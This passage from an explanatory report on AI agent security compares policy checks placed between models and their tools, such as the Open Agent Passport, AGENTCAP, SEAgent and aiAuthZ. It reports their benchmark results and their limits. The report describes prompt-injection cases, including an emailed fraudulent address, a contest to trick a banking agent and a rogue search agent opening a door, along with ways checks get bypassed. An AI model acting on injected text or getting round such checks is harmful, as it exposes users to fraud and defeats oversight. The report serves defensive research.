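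| Effective authority | Send goods anywhere, charge up to 5,000 dollars | Release a queued order without a new check |
| Action | A 430-dollar order to Harbour Road | A 430-dollar order on Thursday |
| What the action relied on | An address in an unverified email | An approval from Monday |
| The model's part | It copied the address into the order | It placed the order as instructed |
| Checks | All passed, and none examined where the address came from | The limit was 500 dollars on Monday, and nothing checked it on Thursday |
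| Weakness | No rule for delivery addresses (CWE-441) | No check at payment (CWE-367) |
| Who can repair it | The company, with a list of approved addresses | Whoever runs the queue |
| Realised harm | The printer went to a fraudster | The order exceeded the new limit by 130 dollars |

The record would also need a permanent identifier, a source for each entry and a way to mark unknown information. The Agent Incident Registry has all three, but its gaps show how hard the other fields are to fill. For 390 of its 487 records, public sources do not reveal whether a safeguard worked. The field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every record, so readers cannot tell from the registry how many of these agents had more authority than their tasks required.

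The missing details are mostly in the logs of the companies concerned, and those companies may delete the logs or prefer not to publish them. In August, an industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, proposed a reporting framework called the Shared AI Findings Exchange. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), the group has more than 120 members, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Participating companies would have to disclose certain agent incidents and keep detailed records of them. Those records would help with permission failures only if they included what the agent was allowed to do at the time, because a log of its actions alone would show an ordinary printer order in both cases.

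## How well do checks placed outside the model work?

A company can put a check between the model and its tools to stop an order like the one to Harbour Road before the printer is sent, whereas an incident record can only help explain the order afterwards. The check compares each proposed tool call with a policy, then allows the call, refuses it or asks a person. It runs outside the model, which can request any call but cannot change the policy.

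### One policy and three calls

For the purchasing agent, the company might write this policy, where the total includes delivery and tax:

```
allow place_order if
    total <= 500
    and the charge does not recur
    and the address is on the company's list
ask the employee if
    only the address fails
refuse every other call
```

| Proposed call | Decision |
|---|---|
| Label printer, 430 dollars, to the office | Allow |
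| Label printer, 430 dollars, to Harbour Road | Ask the employee and show the address |
| Larger printer, 900 dollars, to the office | Refuse |

These decisions do not depend on how convincing the supplier's email was. The check blocks the 900-dollar order even if somebody has tricked the model into treating it as approved by the finance director.

A check outside the model works only if every call passes through it and it blocks calls when it fails. Each call must also include all the facts the check needs. For example, a spending check cannot count a delivery charge that the shop adds later.

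### Rules about tools and arguments

*Before the Tool Call* presents the Open Agent Passport, which uses policies that, like the one above, refer to a tool and the arguments of the call. The passport is a signed credential that lists what an agent may do and within what limits. Before a tool runs, the agent framework sends the call to a policy service. The service confirms that the passport is active, that it covers the requested action and that a policy exists for that action, and then applies the policy's rules. The service refuses the call if any step fails. The median decision time is 53 milliseconds, excluding network time.

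The main evidence comes from a public contest in which people tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorised transfers. At the easiest level, which had a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded (74.6%). At the hardest level, which had a strict policy and a prize of 5,000 dollars, none of 879 attempts succeeded. In several sessions the participant convinced the model to request the transfer, but the service refused it.

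The fall from 74.6% to 0% is weak evidence of how well a usable policy would protect a bank. The paper describes the strict policy in one place as having no permitted actions and a limit of zero dollars, and in another as allowing transfers to listed recipients within a limit. Under the first description, the policy would have blocked every transfer, including legitimate ones. The contest did not test legitimate transfers, and participants chose their own level. Still, hundreds of attempts at persuasion failed to get past the service.

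The paper did not test whether frameworks always consult the service. One of the listed integrations uses a LangChain callback, and Mellafe Zuvic found that code attached to observe a LangChain call cannot block the call through its return value. Such an integration would have to stop the call in some other way. Version 1.0 also judges each call separately, so it would allow ten orders of 480 dollars, although a draft of version 1.1 adds running totals. The paper's author founded APort Technologies, which runs the service.

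Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, adds a check on who is asking. Users sign each message with a secret key, and every tool call must refer to the latest verified message. Across eight attack scenarios, the 14 fully tested models refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, and the gateway blocked every dangerous call they attempted. As Kodathala says, a policy that forbids a tool will naturally block it, but it is useful to know that the outcome was the same whichever model made the call.

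A second test used nine scenarios from *Agents of Chaos*. The full gateway blocked all nine, while a version with argument rules but no identity check blocked four. In the other five, an impostor used a tool that the owner was allowed to use, so the arguments alone could not distinguish the impostor from the owner. Kodathala modelled the reduced version on the Open Agent Passport but did not run the Passport's original code, so the test measures the effect of adding an identity check, not how the gateway compares with the Passport.

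The gateway was also easy to bypass by accident. In tests with two agent frameworks whose built-in tools were still switched on, the model used those tools and never called the gateway. Kodathala's strongest remedy is to keep the passwords and keys on the gateway, so that a tool that bypasses it has no credentials.

### Rules about resources

A rule about a payment tool does not cover a payment made through a browser. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) addresses this by attaching permissions to resources instead of tools. A permission combines a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. Resources form a tree, so permission for a month covers each of its days.

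Each application supplies two functions. One translates a call into the permissions it needs, and the other subtracts those the agent already has. If an agent needs the calendar from 1 June to 15 July but has permission only for June, the first 15 days of July remain and the system refuses the call. Before the agent sees a web page, the system covers the parts that the agent isn't allowed to see or click. The same set of permissions therefore governs both calls and web pages.

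Sharma and Grossman demonstrated the system on a game of noughts and crosses with a protected history, and on a flight booking using Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. It blocked what they expected it to. For instance, an agent with permission to search for flights could not book one. They did not measure how often attacks succeed or how much useful work the system prevents.

The 500-dollar limit is awkward to express in this system because a developer would have to define "checkout under 500 dollars" as a separate resource. The system also relies on each application's translation of calls into permissions. Any element of a web page that the translation does not cover stays visible, so a redesign could expose something that was hidden before. Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining these translations the system's most significant practical limitation.

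### Rules drawn from the task

The policies so far stay the same whatever the agent is doing. Another approach bases permissions on the current task, so that a request for a label printer lets the agent place one order but not buy a membership. Sharma and Grossman describe Conseca, in which a separate model writes a policy for each request. That model receives the user's instruction and other trusted information but no web pages or other untrusted content, so a stranger's text cannot influence the policy. Progent restricts which tools an agent can use and with what arguments, and can also use a model to generate the restrictions.

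*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that fixing the list of operations is not enough by itself. The test used CaMeL, a defence that plans the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone. A homeowner asked an agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added text with a different ID, and the agent made the right calls in the right order but gave the attacker access. The Harbour Road order also combines a permitted operation with a false argument.

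*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) checks both the operation and the source of its arguments. Its sample rule for sending money lists the permitted purposes, requires the agent to have first obtained access to the account balance, and issues a token that covers one payment and expires after 30 seconds. The rule also marks the recipient as a protected argument, which the system refuses if its value came only from untrusted material. If the delivery address were protected in this way, an order to Harbour Road would fail because that address appears only in an unverified email, while an order to the office would pass.

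The system was tested on InjecAgent and on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with 949 attacked cases. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o, and from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Each figure comes from a single run.

Progent, using policies generated by GPT-4o, stopped about as many attacks as AGENTCAP on the same cases, but completed only 68.04% of ordinary tasks, compared with 78.35% for AGENTCAP. It often blocked legitimate tool-call arguments that the generated policies did not cover.

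AGENTCAP also lowers an agent's trust score each time it refuses a call, which could let an attacker disrupt work without redirecting any money. With the default settings, one refusal multiplies the score by 0.7, taking it from 0.8 to 0.56, while the sample rule requires at least 0.8 for a payment. Each normal outcome then raises the score by 1% of the gap between it and 1, so the agent would need 79 of them before it could pay again. An email that provoked a single forbidden call might stop the purchasing agent for the day.

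### Rules about the flow of information

A check on one agent's calls can miss an attack that starts with another agent. Ji and colleagues' defence, SEAgent, records which users, agents, tools and databases have passed information to one another during a task. Each tool, agent and database has labels that show, for example, whether its content comes from a verified source and how sensitive its effects are. SEAgent's rules describe forbidden paths between these components.

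In one demonstration, a user had installed a search agent from an unverified source. When the user ran a search, the search agent sent the smart lock's agent a request to open the front door. The lock agent had permission to open the door, so checking only that agent's permissions would not have stopped the request. SEAgent traced the request back to the unverified agent and blocked it.

Attack success fell to zero on both InjecAgent and AgentDojo, where it had been 39.14% without protection. Ji and colleagues measured the loss of useful work on other benchmarks, which matters because one of their rules is very broad. Once unfiltered outside information has reached the agent, the rule blocks any action of moderate or high sensitivity that changes something or runs code. If the company labelled the employee's mailbox as unfiltered, the rule would block the order to Harbour Road. It would also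 block the legitimate order to the office, because the agent has to read Sam's email to learn which printer to buy.

On API-Bank, a benchmark of ordinary tool use, SEAgent raised only two false alarms. In a second API-Bank test, with the system's memory component switched on, average correctness fell from 72.97% to 68.29%, and correctness on tasks that needed two tools fell from 74.39% to 50.00%. A test with several agents left out the policies, so it doesn't show how much legitimate work they would have blocked. The only evidence that SEAgent protects against confused deputies is the smart-lock case.

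PCAS (Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems) expresses policies in a language based on Datalog. Datalog rules can refer to themselves, so a policy can state that a message depends on everything its sources depended on. *Before the Tool Call* reports that PCAS raised policy compliance from 48% to 93% across leading models, with no violations in the runs it monitored. The compliance rate and the violation count evidently measure different things, since a run without violations would otherwise count as fully compliant.

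### Authority as a set of effects

Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, argue that policies should refer to consequences. For example, a policy would grant permission to disclose one summary to Alice rather than permission to use a mail tool. In their model, each tool has an effect contract, a signed list of everything a call could cause. If κ(c) is the set of effects in the contract for call c, and C is the set of effects granted for the task, the call may run only if κ(c) ⊆ C.

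One paper proves that no unauthorised effect can occur if every contract is complete and every effect passes through a check. Complete contracts are the harder condition to meet. If a supplier passes delivery addresses to an advertiser and its contract doesn't mention this, the check will approve a disclosure that nobody authorised. The paper acknowledges that its proof depends on complete contracts, and it reports no measurements from a working deployment.

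Their model also shows a limit of least privilege. An agent could write a report on the employee's own computer or send the records to an outside service for analysis. The second plan may need no more than permission to send the records, but the task does not require that permission because the first plan would also work. A check that looks at one call at a time cannot recommend the first plan.

Wei and Xiong compared 55 recent systems against the five parts of their model: the grant, the plan, delegation, data flow and the state of the task. No system covered all five. Wei and Xiong chose the parts themselves, but the gaps they found match the results above. For example, AGENTCAP checks where an argument came from, while the Open Agent Passport does not.

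### Comparing the results

In the July 2026 survey of 39 papers, Rashidi criticises researchers for testing each defence against attacks of their own choosing. Rashidi overstates the problem in claiming that none of the papers on access control compares its system with a sandbox or other form of isolation on a common benchmark. Ji and colleagues compare SEAgent, which is in the survey, with an isolation system, IsolateGPT, on the InjecAgent and AgentDojo benchmarks. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 0.82% of cases against IsolateGPT and in none against SEAgent.

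The broader criticism is sound, because even results from the same benchmark are hard to compare.

| System | AgentDojo cases | Model | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | all four areas | not stated with the result | 39.14% → 0% | measured on other benchmarks |
| AGENTCAP | 949 | GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | about 81.5% → 78.35% |
| AGENTCAP | 949 | GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | down 7.2 points |
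| aiAuthZ | 20 per model, banking only | Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3 Flash | 0% → 0% | 100% → 80% |

Three of the four rows end at zero successful attacks, but for different reasons. The two models tested with aiAuthZ already resisted every attack, so the gateway had none left to prevent, and it made a fifth of the ordinary tasks fail. AGENTCAP's policies left gaps that attackers could use against GPT-4o. The same gaps were presumably there for GPT-5.4, but no attack on it succeeded. If so, the zero is partly due to the model, and a company that switched to a weaker one could see attacks succeed.

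The Open Agent Passport and AC4A are not in the table because neither paper reports AgentDojo results. Benchmarks like AgentDojo use attacks prepared in advance. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

Besides injecting text, attackers can get past a check by exploiting flaws in the checking software. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project before it runs the project's code, but versions before 1.0.111 could run that code before the user had answered, according to a CVE record that Rashidi confirmed. At the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, entrants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that only manipulated the model, so every successful entry had to cross a security boundary in the software.

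### When the policy is wrong

Rashidi's other main criticism is that every enforcement system in the survey assumes that its policy is correct. If the company accidentally sets the limit to 5,000 dollars, even a perfect check will enforce the wrong limit.

Such mistakes are evidently common in at least one kind of policy, the list of forbidden commands. ShellSieve, a system that Rashidi covers, tested 1,709 such lists that developers had published on GitHub and found 69.0% to 98.6% of them vulnerable, depending on the type of bypass. As in OpenClaw, rewording a forbidden command could get it past the rule. These figures do not apply to the purchasing agent's policy, which avoids this weakness by permitting a few named actions and refusing the rest.

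Policy designers also make mistakes. Some attacks got past AGENTCAP with GPT-4o because the policy had not protected an argument or had not labelled a field as untrusted. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao had written those policies themselves, with the full list of tools and user tasks in front of them. The SEAgent paper has a smaller error, printing "integrality" instead of the label "integrity" in one rule. The error may exist only in print, but in a live system it could prevent the rule from ever matching, and SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches.

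One response is to test the policy before using it. AGENTCAP includes an analyser that looks for permissions an agent should not hold together and for tasks that the rules make impossible. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, it checked all 28 pairs and found that no agent could delete a customer record because two rules contradicted each other. The analyser can find contradictions and some dangerous combinations, but it cannot detect that the employee meant the 500 dollars to include delivery.

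Another reply is to derive the policy automatically, which several systems do from different material:

- AgentBound reads the source code of an MCP server. The code shows what the server can do, but not what a particular company wants done with it.
- AgentGuardian learns from records of earlier runs. If the agent bought memberships during those runs, the policy may treat memberships as normal.
- Progent and Conseca use a model that reads the task. Yan and colleagues found models unreliable at a similar job.

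Progent's lower completion rate with policies written by GPT-4o gives some idea of how much usefulness is lost, although a newer model might write better policies. AC4A can also generate permissions from a description in ordinary language. It normally shows them to the user before they take effect, so the user has to catch any errors.

### Asking a person

Many designs send doubtful cases to a person, but none of the attack results above involved a human decision. The Open Agent Passport specifies the "ask" outcome, but its reference implementation did not include it. AGENTCAP and aiAuthZ only allow or refuse, and all the rules in the SEAgent tests were refusals. The benchmarks therefore do not measure how many attacks would succeed because somebody clicked "approve".

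Suppose the purchasing agent places 1,000 orders a year. If 5% go to addresses that are not on the company's list, the employee will get 50 approval requests. If one of these is fraudulent, the employee may approve it out of habit after a few months of legitimate requests. This approval fatigue also leads people to turn requests off, as the three developers did in the database case.

SEAgent offers the shortcut "always allow this pattern", which creates a new rule that takes priority over the existing ones, so a single careless answer can become permanent. AC4A's shortcut is a mode called YOLO, in which a model grants whatever permission the agent lacks and the agent tries again. Sharma and Grossman say this mode provides no security beyond a log.

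Wei and Xiong propose reporting the number of approvals per completed task alongside the usual measures of security. For the purchasing agent, that is 50 approvals for 1,000 tasks, or 0.05. They would require fresh approval for effects that nobody can reverse in practice, such as disclosures and some payments. If the company treated every payment as irreversible, the number would rise to at least 1, and the employee would again have to confirm each order. They also want requests to show the consequence and a less intrusive alternative. They say it is an open question whether people would understand such requests better than they understand permission requests on phones.

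Rashidi cites a review of dozens of papers and deployed systems, which found that academic work hardly covers the approval methods companies use.

### Standards and controls in use

NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. *Before the Tool Call* lists its three parts as industry-led standards, community-developed protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has also published a concept paper on software and AI agent identity. According to Wei and Xiong, it lists the open problems as identification, authorisation, delegation and logging.

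A concept paper sets out questions but does not tell developers what a check must do. The Agent-to-Agent protocol's guide for companies requires agents to enforce "appropriate authorization" before sensitive actions, but it also does not specify how. *Before the Tool Call* asks standards bodies to recognise checks before each action as a separate category of control, which would require, among other things, a refusal whenever no valid decision exists. Its author would benefit commercially from such a requirement.

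Companies that sell related products have sponsored much of the survey evidence on what organisations use today. Gravitee, which sells software for managing connections between programs, reported that 27.2% of engineering teams had abandoned the authorisation in their agent framework and written their own. This suggests that those teams were dissatisfied with the frameworks, but not whether their replacements work better. Kiteworks, a data security company, reported that 37% of organisations had controls that restrict an agent to a stated purpose, and that 90% of government organisations lacked them. *Before the Tool Call* cites both surveys in support of its own product.

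Direct measurement is more informative but answers a narrower question. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 study of 7,973 publicly reachable MCP servers, which found that 40.55% offered their tools without authentication. Some of these may provide only public information, which needs no login. But the study also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.
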